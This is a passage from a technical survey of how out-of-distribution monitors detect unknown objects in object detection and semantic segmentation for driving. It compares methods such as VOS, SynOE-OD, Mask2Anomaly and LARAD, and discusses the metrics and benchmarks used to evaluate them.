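2. The detector discards boxes whose confidence is below a threshold. Engineers usually choose the threshold that gives the best results on known objects.
3. If several remaining boxes overlap heavily, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 keep the most confident one and drop the others as duplicates.
4. The monitor scores the retained boxes and marks some of them as unknown. The rest keep their labels.

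An unknown object may pass the confidence threshold in step 2 because it resembles a known class. For example, a fox might get a "dog" box with a confidence of 0.8, which the monitor can flag. But often no box around the object reaches the threshold, so the monitor has no box to flag.

This happens because training treats everything without a label as background, as *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues, 2026) explains. If some training images show unlabelled ladders, the detector learns to ignore ladders. Step 3 can also lose objects. If a shop-window dummy gets a "pedestrian" box that overlaps heavily with a real pedestrian's, the detector may drop the dummy's box as a duplicate.

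Detectors designed to find unknown objects can also miss them when other boxes score nearly as high. *NEST* (2026) describes a detector that keeps 100 predictions per image. When one of its settings was too low, loosely fitting boxes scored almost as high as boxes on unknown objects, and when the setting was too high, boxes on plain background did. In either case, boxes on unknown objects could be left out of the 100.

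### Virtual outlier synthesis

Virtual outlier synthesis (VOS) trains a detector to be less confident about unfamiliar objects by adding artificial examples of unfamiliar data. Du (2025), whose thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* includes the method, attributes overconfidence to ordinary training, which only minimises errors on data like the training data.

The method first collects the features of all training boxes of a class, such as "car", and fits a Gaussian distribution to them. It then draws random points from the distribution and keeps only very unlikely ones. For class $k$, with average features $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a virtual outlier $v$ satisfies

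$$\mathcal{N}(v;\, \mu_k, \Sigma) < \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small density. If a feature of car boxes had a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, VOS might discard a draw of 11 and keep one of 16.5. Training then teaches the network to be uncertain about these points, and in service the monitor uses the energy score.

Because the outliers are lists of features rather than pictures, engineers don't have to collect unusual images and check that they contain no known objects, according to *VOS* (2022). However, Ilyas and colleagues point out that the outliers go only into the part of the network that labels boxes. VOS can therefore change how the detector labels a box around a ladder, but it does not teach the detector to propose that box.

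The benchmark published with VOS could not reveal this weakness. Its two sets of normal images are Pascal VOC, which contains photographs with 20 labelled classes such as dogs, chairs and people, and BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes. The anomalous images come from two general photo collections, COCO and OpenImages. The benchmark assumes that none of them shows a known object, so it counts every box in them as wrong. It also counts every box in the normal test images as right. AUROC and FPR95 then measure how well the monitor separates the two groups of boxes.

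Montoya and colleagues found that the assumption was false. People or body parts appeared in 106 of the anomalous images, and dining tables, a Pascal VOC class, appeared in 142. The labels missed many of the tables because they covered only the food and cutlery on top. When a detector correctly found a person in one of these images, the benchmark counted it as an error.

A larger problem was the number of images without any boxes. Faster R-CNN trained on driving scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the COCO pictures. When trained on Pascal VOC, it drew none in 27% of the OpenImages pictures and 36% of the COCO pictures. The published AUROC for the driving-scene model on OpenImages therefore covered only about 40% of the OpenImages pictures. Training that model with VOS reduced the share without boxes only from 59% to 54%.

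### Unknown recall and open-set error

Montoya and colleagues built their own benchmark of 7,767 images by removing images with known objects, adding new images and checking each by eye. For detectors trained on Pascal VOC, they divided the anomalous images into near and far. The near images show objects like foxes, zebras and laptops, which resemble the known dogs, horses and televisions. They call the images for the driving detectors "farther" because, when compared using CLIP, these images resembled the training data even less.

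They then used the labels in the anomalous images to check what happened to each unknown object. A predicted box matches an object if its overlap with the true box is at least half the total area that the two boxes cover. Each unknown object is then found (a matching box marked "unknown"), mistaken (a matching box with a known label) or ignored (no matching box). With $N_f$, $N_m$ and $N_i$ as the three counts,

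$$\text{unknown recall} = \frac{N_f}{N_f+N_m+N_i}, \qquad \text{nOSE} = \frac{N_m}{N_f+N_m+N_i}.$$

The second measure, the normalised open-set error (nOSE), is the share of unknown objects that the system reports as known ones. Earlier work reported only the count $N_m$, which is hard to compare between test sets of different sizes.

Suppose the test images contain a sofa, a ladder, a camel and a crate, all unknown to the detector. The detector draws a "car" box around the sofa and misses the other three. The monitor gives the sofa's box a higher anomaly score than any box in the normal images and marks it as unknown. AUROC is 100%, and FPR95 and nOSE are both 0%, all perfect scores. But the system found only one of the four unknown objects, so unknown recall is 25%.

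Suppose another detector draws a box around each of the four objects. Three of the boxes score higher than every normal box, but the camel's box scores lower than all of them and keeps the label "horse". Unknown recall rises to 75% and nOSE to 25%, but the AUROC falls to 75%, so the old measure ranks this detector below the one that missed three objects.

### How many unknown objects the monitors found

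Monitors found about 14% of the near unknown objects, averaged over detectors and monitors. Output monitors found about 3% of the farthest objects, and feature monitors about 9%. Results varied widely between detectors, however, as those on COCO images show. "Found" is unknown recall and "mistaken" is nOSE, both in per cent.

| Detector and monitor | Near: found | Near: mistaken | Far: found | Far: mistaken | Farther: found | Farther: mistaken |
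|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, energy | 24.8 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, Mahalanobis | 0.2 | 44.6 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Faster R-CNN with VOS, energy | 24.6 | 20.5 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| YOLOv8, softmax | 11.0 | 32.3 | 5.7 | 18.7 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| RT-DETR, energy | 0.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 0.0 | 28.6 |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis | 22.8 | 0.9 | 6.6 | 0.7 | 25.0 | 0.2 |

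The energy score detected unknown objects much better than Mahalanobis distance did with Faster R-CNN trained on Pascal VOC. With RT-DETR, it detected none, while Mahalanobis distance flagged nearly every unknown object that the detector had drawn a box around. An engineer therefore cannot choose a monitor for one detector from results on another.

The 9% for feature monitors comes mostly from RT-DETR. With Faster R-CNN, feature monitors found only about 3% of the farthest objects, no more than energy did. RT-DETR may also have had an unfair advantage, because Montoya and colleagues started from a version trained on COCO, the source of many of the "unknown" objects. The model had therefore been trained with labels for those objects before it was trained on driving scenes.

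"Found" and "mistaken" add up to the share of unknown objects with a matching box, which is the most that any monitor could find. For ordinary Faster R-CNN, this share was at most about 45% for near objects, 21% for far ones and 5% for the farthest.

VOS shows how little a better score helps under such a limit. With the energy monitor, it raised Faster R-CNN's AUROC on all six anomaly sets, for example from 72.4% to 84.8% on the farthest COCO images. Unknown recall on those images rose only from 3.0% to 4.7%. On near OpenImages images, unknown recall fell from 15.2% to 12.8%, although the AUROC rose from 81.5% to 84.4%. Another monitor, using activations from an earlier layer of Faster R-CNN, reached an AUROC of 96.6% on the farthest COCO images but found only 4.2% of the unknown objects.

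Some alarms also flagged the wrong thing. With Faster R-CNN and energy, 76% of the boxes marked "unknown" in near COCO images matched a labelled unknown object, but only 23% did in the farthest COCO images. The true figures may be higher, because COCO and OpenImages do not label every object, and the benchmark counts a false alarm if the system finds, for example, an unlabelled suitcase. Montoya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the old measures alongside the new ones.

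### Why near unknowns are easier to find

In image classification, near anomalies are usually harder to catch than far ones. For detectors, near objects had the higher unknown recall in most of the tests, except for RT-DETR's results on the farthest COCO images. Montoya and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because detectors have to locate objects. A detector that has learned to draw boxes around dogs will often draw one around a fox, but it may miss a toaster if the toaster has nothing in common with any class it knows. A classifier labels both without having to locate them.

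A fox's resemblance to a dog makes the detector more likely to draw a box around it, and also makes the monitor more likely to accept the label "dog". Montoya and colleagues found a higher nOSE for near objects, but much of the increase comes from near objects having more boxes. When Faster R-CNN drew a matching box in a COCO image, the energy monitor flagged it for 61% of near objects and 50% of far ones. For OpenImages, the figures were 46% and 53%. Distance thus had a large effect on whether an object got a box, but no consistent effect on how often energy flagged the box.

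The comparison with the farthest objects is weaker evidence because the training data also differs. A detector trained on driving scenes may ignore a toaster because it looks unlike a car, or because the detector learned from road images to ignore small things at the edge of the picture. The drop from 24.8% to 9.9% for Faster R-CNN is more informative, because the comparison of near and far objects uses the same trained detectors.

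A simple remedy is to lower the confidence threshold in step 2, which gives the monitor more boxes to examine. Montoya and colleagues suggested this but did not test it. The extra boxes will include many on shadows, signs and other background, which the monitor will have to distinguish from real objects.

### Monitoring the whole image

A monitor that checks the activations for the entire image does not need bounding boxes. In *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, Hashemi, Křetínskỳ and colleagues built one for PolyYolo, a detector trained on the Cityscapes street images. For each neuron in one of the network's last layers, the monitor records the mean and standard deviation of the activation over 500 training images. It treats activations within about two standard deviations of the mean as normal.

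For a new image, the monitor computes the share of neurons outside their range and compares it with the shares for 100 other normal images. If 12% of the neurons are outside their range and only 3 of the 100 images have a share that high, the monitor rejects the new image, because Hashemi and colleagues set the limit at 5 of 100.

An earlier version for classifiers had separate ranges for each class. Hashemi and colleagues dropped these because a street image shows several classes at once, and because a pedestrian affects only a few neurons, which differ depending on where the pedestrian is in the image.

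Using the better of two layers, the monitor flagged 3 of 100 normal images and all 200 images from two other driving collections. It also flagged every image with strong noise and 91 of 100 with moderate noise. Mild noise already made PolyYolo miss many objects, though it still found large ones, but the monitor flagged only 7 of 100 images with mild noise.

The perfect result on the other collections is hard to interpret. One of them, KITTI, also shows a German city from a car, and Hashemi and colleagues did not measure how well PolyYolo worked on it. If PolyYolo worked well there, the monitor's alarms would be unnecessary. They also did not test single unknown objects in otherwise normal streets. A ladder in the lane would probably affect few neurons, just as a pedestrian does, so this monitor seems better suited to noise and new surroundings.

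### Training on synthetic outliers

Ilyas and colleagues instead teach the detector to draw boxes around unknown objects. Their method, SynOE-OD, gives the detector one extra class for everything unusual and trains it on street images with artificial objects added:

1. ChatGPT lists 90 things that are unusual in a street, such as penguins, sofas and vacuum cleaners.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints one of them over a known object or onto an empty part of the road.
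3. Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for whatever a text prompt names, draws an exact box around the new object.
4. The detector trains on the altered images, with both the real objects and the added ones labelled.

Step 3 also catches failures of the image generator, which sometimes painted another car instead of a penguin. Grounding DINO recognised a car in 1,307 of the 9,952 replacements, and Ilyas and colleagues restored the original images. Without this correction, the detector would have learned that some cars are unknown objects, and its average precision (AP) on cars would have been 51.0% instead of 54.7%.

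The main training set had 10,702 images with 82,197 known objects and 15,604 synthetic ones. Ilyas and colleagues tested the trained detector on real photographs with unusual objects, and compared it with VOS and with a detector trained only on known classes. They counted every box from the known-classes detector as an alarm. The table gives unknown recall, with the number of false alarms in brackets.

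| Test images | Known classes only | VOS | SynOE-OD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadObstacle | 25.5% (144) | 2.9% (17) | 85.2% (471) |
| RoadAnomaly | 60.9% (6,772) | 39.8% (2,359) | 57.3% (1,222) |
| LostAndFound | 28.7% (3,932) | 17.3% (921) | 64.6% (2,565) |

On RoadAnomaly, treating every box as an alarm found slightly more objects than SynOE-OD but raised more than five times as many false alarms. SynOE-OD still raised about two false alarms for every object it found on LostAndFound and about three on RoadAnomaly. A car that braked for every alarm would brake too often, so its planner would need further evidence, for example from a distance sensor or several consecutive frames.

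SynOE-OD also did better than the best earlier method on OoDIS, a benchmark that measures how well systems locate unusual objects in streets. The earlier method uses text prompts to find unknown objects without special training. AP here is averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely the box must fit the object. The best version of SynOE-OD on each test set raised AP from 48.5% to 57.6% on RoadObstacle, from 22.7% to 29.4% on RoadAnomaly and from 22.7% to 39.2% on Fishyscapes.

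The improvement on new roads may be slightly smaller than these gains, because Ilyas and colleagues compared training settings on some of the same test images, from RoadObstacle, RoadAnomaly and LostAndFound. Tuning is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though, because the largest gain was on Fishyscapes, which they did not use in those comparisons.

Another concern is that 20 of the 90 listed objects also occur in the test images. Ilyas and colleagues compared removing those 20 from training with removing 20 others. With one detector, AP fell by at most 1.5 points without the overlapping objects and by less than 1 point without the 20 others. With another detector, AP on LostAndFound fell by 3.6 points without the overlapping objects and by 4.1 points without the 20 others. The variety of training objects seems to matter about as much as whether they match the test objects.

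Exact boxes matter far more. AP on RoadObstacle was 46.9% when the detector trained on the refined boxes, but 1.3% when it trained on the rough areas given to the image generator. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the effect of leaving 2,741 synthetic objects unlabelled in the training images, and AP on RoadAnomaly fell from 26.0% to 20.0%. This is direct evidence that unlabelled objects in training images teach a detector to ignore unusual objects.

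With the extra class, average AP on known objects fell from 40.8% to 38.8%. Bicycles had the largest drop, from 35.8% to 32.3%. They were rare in the training images, and the generator had painted over more than a third of them. Using a quarter of the synthetic objects kept most of the benefit, with an AP of 46.4% on RoadObstacle instead of 48.7%, and lowered AP on known objects by only 0.4 points.

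Small objects remain hard to detect. On RoadAnomaly, one version of SynOE-OD had an average precision of 60.9% on large objects and 3.7% on small ones. An object far down the road looks small, so the detector may find it only when the car has little distance left to brake.

### Errors of position and size

A box can also have the right label but be in the wrong place. Monitors that score only the label, such as softmax and energy, do not check for this. The usual requirement for a match is also loose. A predicted box of exactly the right size that lies a third of its width too far to the left still counts as a match, because it overlaps the true box in half of their combined area. Missing a third of the object may matter for reading a railway signal or driving past a cyclist.

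One remedy is to enlarge every box by a safety margin. Conformal prediction can set the size of this margin, using the model's past errors to achieve a known success rate. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) explains that, to contain at least 90% of objects completely, engineers can allow each of the box's four sides to fail 2.5% of the time. The whole box then fails at most 10% of the time, which is the sum of the four failure rates.

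For example, suppose engineers compare 1,000 predicted boxes with the true ones and find that only 25 objects extend more than 8 pixels beyond the left side of their predicted box. They then move the left side of every future box outwards by 8 pixels. If the right side also needs 8 pixels and the top and bottom need 5 each, a box of 40 by 100 pixels becomes one of 56 by 110, and its area grows by 54%.

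*Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) tested such margins with a target of 90% coverage. Before the margins were added, only 10.6% of the detected signals lay completely inside their boxes. Small errors can produce a figure this low. If each side independently had an even chance of cutting off part of the signal, only one box in 16 would contain all of it. Adding a fixed number of pixels raised coverage to 92.1%, and adding margins proportional to the size of the box raised it to 89.4%.

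An application may not need boxes that cover every pixel of an object. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023) also considers a guarantee that boxes cover, say, 90% of the object's pixels on average. Neither guarantee ensures that the boxes are small enough to be useful. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) found that a detector with better scores on standard measures does not always end up with tighter boxes, because its initial boxes may have been larger.

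The success rate is also an average over all objects. Suppose 80% of the objects are cars, whose boxes succeed 95% of the time, and 20% are pedestrians, whose boxes succeed 70% of the time. The average is 90%, although 30% of the pedestrians stick out of their boxes. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) avoids this by setting separate margins for each class. Because the predicted class may be wrong, the method first computes a set of plausible labels for each object. A box that might show a car or a pedestrian can then get the larger of the two margins.

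No label in any such set is correct for an unknown object, so a guarantee for known classes does not cover it. The guarantee also depends on future images coming from the same source as those used to set the margins. If those images all came from clear days, the margins may be too small in fog, so the operator needs a separate monitor for visibility.

Adding margins to the predicted boxes cannot help with objects that the detector misses. If a detector finds 60% of railway signals and its enlarged boxes fully contain 90% of those, only 54% of all signals lie fully inside a box.

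## Experiments on image segmentation

A segmentation model labels every pixel, including those of unknown objects, whereas a detector can miss an unknown object by drawing no box around it. The monitor gives each pixel a score, producing an anomaly map the size of the image. The difficult step is identifying objects from that map.

### Fragments and boundaries

The simplest monitor computes the maximum softmax score at each pixel and flags every pixel whose score is below a threshold. Suppose a sofa lies on the road. The network may label its cushions "car", its legs "pole" and its seat "road", each with a different confidence. The monitor may then flag only some of these parts, so the sofa shows up as separate patches.

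Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases another. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) shows an image where a low threshold captures a whole anomalous object along with a lot of background, while a higher one removes much of the background but also part of the object. The method uses a detector to draw boxes around suspicious objects, then applies different thresholds inside and outside the boxes. An object the detector misses still gets the background threshold.

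Monitors also raise false alarms at ordinary boundaries between classes. Many networks compute logits for blocks of pixels, such as 16 by 16, and interpolate between the blocks. Suppose one block shows road, with logits of 8 for "road" and 0 for "car", and the next block shows a car, with logits of 0 and 8. At the centre of either block, the largest softmax probability is above 99.9%. Halfway between the centres, both logits are 4, so the probability is 50%. Using the largest logit as the score doesn't help, because it also falls, from 8 to 4.

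These uncertain bands cover many pixels. A car 300 pixels wide and 200 high has an outline of about 1,000 pixels, so a band 4 pixels wide along it covers about 4,000.

### Small obstacles in large images

Suppose an obstacle covers 1,000 pixels of a million-pixel image, and the monitor flags all of them along with 1% of the other pixels. It then wrongly flags 9,990 pixels, so its precision is 1,000/10,990, or about 9%.

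A high AUROC can hide a low average precision (AP). *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) lists results for Fishyscapes Static, a set of street images with added objects. The maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 89% but an AP of only 14%, and the largest logit has an AUROC of 93% and an AP of 28%.

*Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) tested monitors on a more extreme case, AsRO, a collection of video frames from Chinese roads. The best monitor reached an AUROC of 98.8% but an AP of only 2.1%. A random score had an AP of 0.02%, roughly the share of obstacle pixels. At the threshold that caught 95% of the obstacle pixels, the monitor also flagged 3.9% of all other pixels, so only about one flagged pixel in 200 lay on an obstacle.

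Pixel counts also don't show where the false pixels are. The 9,990 in the example could form one large false obstacle in the lane, which would make a car brake, or thin lines around parked cars, which a filter for narrow regions might remove.

### Fishyscapes and SegmentMeIfYouCan

Most experiments use two benchmarks, both for networks trained on the 19 classes of Cityscapes. One of them, Fishyscapes, has a real part and an artificial part. The real part comes from Lost and Found, an earlier collection of small objects on German streets. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* that the original collection counted children and bicycles as anomalies, although Cityscapes has classes for them, and that Fishyscapes uses a filtered version. The artificial part, Static, places objects from Pascal VOC photographs on Cityscapes images. The public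 validation sets contain only 100 real and 30 artificial images.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks of photographs. The anomaly track has 100 test images with many kinds of unusual objects, often large. The obstacle track has 327 test images of small hazards on the road, some taken at night or in frost. Many papers also use RoadAnomaly, an older set of 60 images with animals, rocks and debris.

According to Xia and colleagues, anomalies cover 13.8% of the pixels in the anomaly track and 0.12% in the obstacle track. If every pixel were included in the evaluation, random scores would have an AP of about 14% in the anomaly track and 0.1% in the obstacle track, so an AP of 50% would be much harder to achieve in the obstacle track.

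Both benchmarks use AP and FPR95, with anomalous pixels as the positive class. These pixel measures favour large objects. If an image contains a trailer of 99,500 pixels and a stone of 500, a monitor that finds only the trailer catches 99.5% of the anomalous pixels but one object out of two. SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore adds three measures that give each object the same weight:

- The adjusted overlap (sIoU) compares a real obstacle with the flagged regions that touch it. It divides the area they share by the area they cover together, leaving out flagged pixels that correctly lie on another obstacle.
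- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of a flagged region that lies on real obstacles.
- The F1 score combines the number of obstacles found, obstacles missed and false regions, averaged over several requirements for how good the overlap must be.

Pixel and object measures can rank monitors in opposite orders. On Lost and Found videos, Rai and colleagues' monitor had a pixel AUROC of 98.4% and an object F1 of 14.7%, while EAM, an older monitor, had 84.2% and 46.7%. The object measures need a threshold, and a badly chosen one could account for some of the difference.

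### Scoring masks instead of pixels

Newer monitors use networks such as Mask2Former, which outputs a fixed number of masks, often 100, instead of labelling each pixel independently. Mask $i$ has a value $m_i(p)$ between 0 and 1 at every pixel $p$, and a probability $c_{i,k}$ for each class $k$. One mask might cover the road and another a car.

Mask2Anomaly multiplies each mask's class probabilities by its value at the pixel, adds up the products over all masks, and takes the class with the largest total:

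$$S(p) = 1 - \max_k \sum_i c_{i,k}\, m_i(p).$$

In a per-pixel softmax, the probabilities of the known classes must add up to 1, even at a pixel that shows an unknown object such as a deer. Mask values don't have to add up to 1, so they can all be low at the same pixel, which makes the anomaly score close to 1.

Maskomaly uses the output of an ordinary Mask2Former without retraining it. Yan and Elger describe its steps:

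1. Start with a rejection score of 1 at every pixel.
2. For each mask whose best class is a known one with a probability above 0.7, multiply that probability by the mask's value at the pixel and subtract the product from 1. Keep the result if it is lower than the current score.
3. Start an acceptance score at 0, and raise it wherever one of four particular masks is active. These masks tend to respond to unusual objects.
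4. Add 60% of the rejection score to 40% of the acceptance score.

At a pixel on the deer, a road mask with a class probability of 0.99 might have a value of 0.10, and a pedestrian mask with a probability of 0.60 might have a value of 0.30. If no other mask contributes at that pixel, the totals in Mask2Anomaly's formula are 0.10 for "road" and 0.18 for "pedestrian", so the score is 0.82. Maskomaly leaves out the pedestrian mask because 0.60 is below its limit, and its rejection score is 0.90. On plain road, where the road mask has a value of 0.98, both scores are 0.03.

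Boundaries can still cause problems. Where a road mask and a car mask both fade to 0.5, both formulas give about 0.5, so Maskomaly needs an extra smoothing step. Another weakness is that Maskomaly relies on four masks (numbers 31, 32, 49 and 83) that were found by checking which masks of one trained network react to anomalies. A retrained network would probably need a new search.

When Yan and Elger reran Maskomaly, it had an AP of 73% on RoadAnomaly but only 17% on the small objects of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. They added a check of the road surface, which fills in the outline of the road mask and looks for holes. CLIP then compares each hole with the names of the 19 known classes, and if none fits well, the hole gets a score of 0.99. This raised the 17% to 67%, and to 75% when CLIP could also match holes to general phrases such as "an unexpected object on the road". The road mask must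 already have left holes at many of the obstacles, so Maskomaly's low AP probably came mostly from high scores elsewhere in the image.

### Training with pasted objects

Many of the strongest monitors also train on artificial anomalies. Engineers cut an object out of a general photo collection such as COCO, choosing a class that Cityscapes lacks, and paste it into a street image. With $m$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the new image is

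$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-m) \odot x_{\text{street}} + m \odot x_{\text{object}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The same mask marks which pixels are anomalous, so nobody has to label the image by hand. Training then pushes the network towards high uncertainty or high energy on those pixels.

Training with pasted objects raised the AP of RbA, a mask-level monitor, from 61% to 71% on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, from 78% to 85% on RoadAnomaly and from 59% to 75% on Fishyscapes Static. The gain was largest on Static, but the anomalies in that dataset are also pasted, so a network can do well there by learning to recognize pasting.

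A high score on Static does not guarantee a high score on other data. PEBAL, an energy-based monitor, has an AP of 92% on Static but 10% on the 30 validation images of the obstacle track, where plain maximum softmax has 43%. PEBAL trains on pasted objects, but this alone does not explain its low score, because Meta-OoD does too and reaches 94% on the same images.

Pasted objects often have the wrong brightness, colour or size for the scene. According to *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), they also teach a network to look for unfamiliar textures. The network may then miss a traffic cone or rubbish bin in the lane, because these objects often stand beside the road and their textures are familiar. Mu, Chen and Xu built over 6,000 training images by moving such objects from the background of Cityscapes images onto the road, and removed implausible results by hand. Adding these images raised average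 precision (AP) on RoadAnomaly from 92.1% to 94.1%. RoadAnomaly mostly contains animals, rocks and debris, so the test hardly measures whether the monitor now catches cones in the lane.

As with classifiers and detectors, this training can make the network worse on known classes. Xia and colleagues point to RPL, a monitor that avoids this by freezing the original network and training only an added module. LARAD does the same.

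### Results from maximum softmax to 2026

The table gives AP in per cent except in the fourth column. The first three rows come from Yan and Elger, and the others from Mu and colleagues, who collected published results. SML rescales the largest logit for each class. UNO adds a class for outliers, and PixOOD scores pixels using the features of a network pretrained on a very large image collection.

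| Monitor | Unit | RoadAnomaly | RoadAnomaly, FPR95 | Anomaly track | Obstacle track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | Pixel | 20.6 | 68.4 | – | – |
| Largest logit | Pixel | 24.4 | 64.9 | – | – |
| SML | Pixel | 25.8 | 49.7 | – | – |
| PEBAL | Pixel | 45.1 | 44.6 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
| Mask2Anomaly | Mask | 79.7 | 13.5 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| RbA | Mask | 85.4 | 6.9 | 90.9 | 91.8 |
| UNO | Mask | 88.5 | 7.4 | 96.3 | 93.2 |
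| PixOOD | Pixel | 96.4 | 4.3 | 68.9 | 88.9 |
| LARAD | Mask | 94.1 | 4.0 | 96.6 | 90.6 |

Monitors have improved greatly, but none is best on every benchmark. PixOOD has the best AP on RoadAnomaly but does much worse in the anomaly track, which has similar content. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, it reaches 93.6%, compared with 77.8% for LARAD. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's lower score to its reliance on scene layout, which helps little with very small, isolated objects. LARAD also flagged a carriage and distant mountains because the training scenes contained nothing like them.

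A gap of a few points between two monitors is weak evidence that one is better, because the same monitor can score differently when it is rerun. Maskomaly's published results on RoadAnomaly are 80.8% AP and 12.0% FPR95, but Yan and Elger's rerun got 73.2% and 28.9%. These differences are larger than most of the gaps between the newer monitors.

Results on road scenes may not carry over to other kinds of images. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* (Nayal, Salloum and colleagues, 2025) compares monitors on ADE-OoD, a dataset of general photographs. Maskomaly has an average precision of 28% and Mask2Anomaly 18%, compared with 62% for a nearest-neighbour monitor.

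LARAD takes 0.07 seconds per image and RbA takes 0.18, though on different graphics cards. A car at 50 km/h travels about 1 metre while LARAD processes an image and 2.5 metres while RbA does.

### Unknown objects and wrong labels in BRAVO

A segmentation model can also put wrong labels on familiar objects. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition that tested models on both familiar and unknown objects and drew nearly 100 entries. The test images included real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, Cityscapes images with artificial raindrops or lens flares, and two sets with unknown objects. One score measured how well a model labelled known pixels and how well its confidence separated right labels from wrong ones. The other measured how well low confidence picked out unknown objects.

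The entries' scores for known pixels and for unknown objects were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). The final ranking used the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower one. For example, an entry that scored 66.3 for known pixels and 22.5 for unknown objects received 33.6.

The winning team from Eindhoven also ran the cleanest comparison of pixels and masks. They trained the same large network, DINOv2, once with a simple layer that labels pixels and once with Mask2Former's masks. All figures are in per cent:

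| Measure | Pixels | Masks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling accuracy (mean overlap per class) | 77.6 | 78.2 |
| Unknown objects: AP | 74.3 | 84.1 |
| Unknown objects: normal pixels flagged when 95% of unknown ones are caught | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| Known pixels: AUROC for right against wrong labels | 92.3 | 87.9 |
| Known pixels: wrong labels accepted when 95% of right ones are accepted | 37.6 | 63.6 |

Masks were clearly better for unknown objects but clearly worse for errors on known ones. The experiments used Mask2Former without adjusting its confidence, so some of the shortfall on known objects may be avoidable. An engineer who chooses a monitor based only on Fishyscapes or SegmentMeIfYouCan could still pick one that misses most wrong labels on ordinary pedestrians and cars.

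The competition results also suggest that much of the progress since maximum softmax comes from better networks rather than better anomaly scores. The winning entry used plain maximum softmax. The AP of this score on unknown objects was 30% with a small network pretrained on ImageNet, 59% with a DINOv2 network of the same size pretrained on far more images, and 82% with the large DINOv2 network that won. Training on several street collections instead of Cityscapes alone did not improve the results.

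### Unknown objects in bad weather

BRAVO mostly tests weather and unknown objects separately. The fog and snow images count only towards the score for known pixels, so detecting an unknown object in fog, such as a deer, doesn't improve a monitor's score. The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025) kept the same test images and added a track for models trained only on synthetic data.

Xia and colleagues combined the two problems in ComsAmy, a set of 468 internet photographs with 48 kinds of anomaly; 218 of the photographs show rain, night, frost, fog, blizzards or sandstorms. They report that existing monitors perform substantially worse, and in their examples Mask2Anomaly fails in rain and darkness. Their own method combines energy with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, and they train it on scenes with generated objects blended in. Averaged over ComsAmy and older benchmarks, it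 raised AP by about 5 points and lowered FPR95 by about 10.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead used synthetic images in *ClimaOoD*, which let them choose the weather in each street scene. An image generator generated the scene and then added an object in a box scaled for its distance. Across four monitors, the average FPR95 was 7.8% in clear weather and 11.0% in bad weather. AP fell most in tunnels and at night, by 3 to 5 points.

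The increase of 3.2 points means that the monitor wrongly flags about 32,000 more of every million normal pixels. FPR95 uses a new threshold for each group of images, whereas a car would keep the threshold chosen beforehand. With that fixed threshold, the monitor will miss more obstacles if fog lowers their scores, and it will raise more false alarms than FPR95 shows if fog raises the scores of the background. Generated fog may also be easier than real fog, because the generator determines how much of the object stays visible.

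### What video adds

An obstacle in one frame of a car's video will usually be in the next, but a monitor that scores each frame separately may flag a box on the road, miss it in a later frame and then flag it again. Rai and colleagues assembled four sets of videos from Germany, India and China to test whether using several frames helps. The largest, AsRO, has 12,480 frames with traffic cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins on the road.

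Consistency over a run of frames was measured as the harmonic mean of two percentages. The first is the share of pixels belonging to an obstacle in every frame that the monitor also flags in every frame. The second is the share of pixels belonging to the background in every frame that the monitor never flags. The second is needed because a monitor that flags the whole image would score 100% on the first. It would score 0% on the second, which makes the harmonic mean 0%.

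Their best method, CC-SAM2, processes two frames at a time. It builds on SAM 2, a model that learned from millions of masks to outline objects in images and video. The table compares it with the best single-image monitor on each measure, in per cent:

| Videos | FPR95: CC-SAM2 | FPR95: best single-image | F1: CC-SAM2 | F1: best single-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOS (Germany) | 3.7 | 7.7 | 28.1 | 32.0 |
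| Lost and Found (Germany) | 6.2 | 22.8 | 14.7 | 46.7 |
| LidarSOD (India) | 25.6 | 26.1 | 3.3 | 14.9 |
| AsRO (China) | 3.9 | 64.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

CC-SAM2 flagged fewer normal pixels on all four sets but was worse at finding whole obstacles on three of them. On AsRO, every monitor practically failed to find whole obstacles. The largest logit, which is computed one frame at a time, had a consistency of 52% on Lost and Found and 60% on SOS, compared with 54% and 43% for CC-SAM2.

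Rai and colleagues credit the low false alarm rates to the use of several frames. Their experiment doesn't isolate that effect, because CC-SAM2 starts from a network with much broader training than most of its rivals, and they didn't test it on single frames. On SOS, AP fell from 65% with two frames to 43% with four and 17% with eight. They point out that these videos have only about three labelled frames a second, so a car at 50 km/h moves more than 4 metres between frames, and the obstacle shifts and grows in the image. Neighbouring frames would be much more alike at a camera's full frame rate, and longer sequences might help.

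## Experiments on regression

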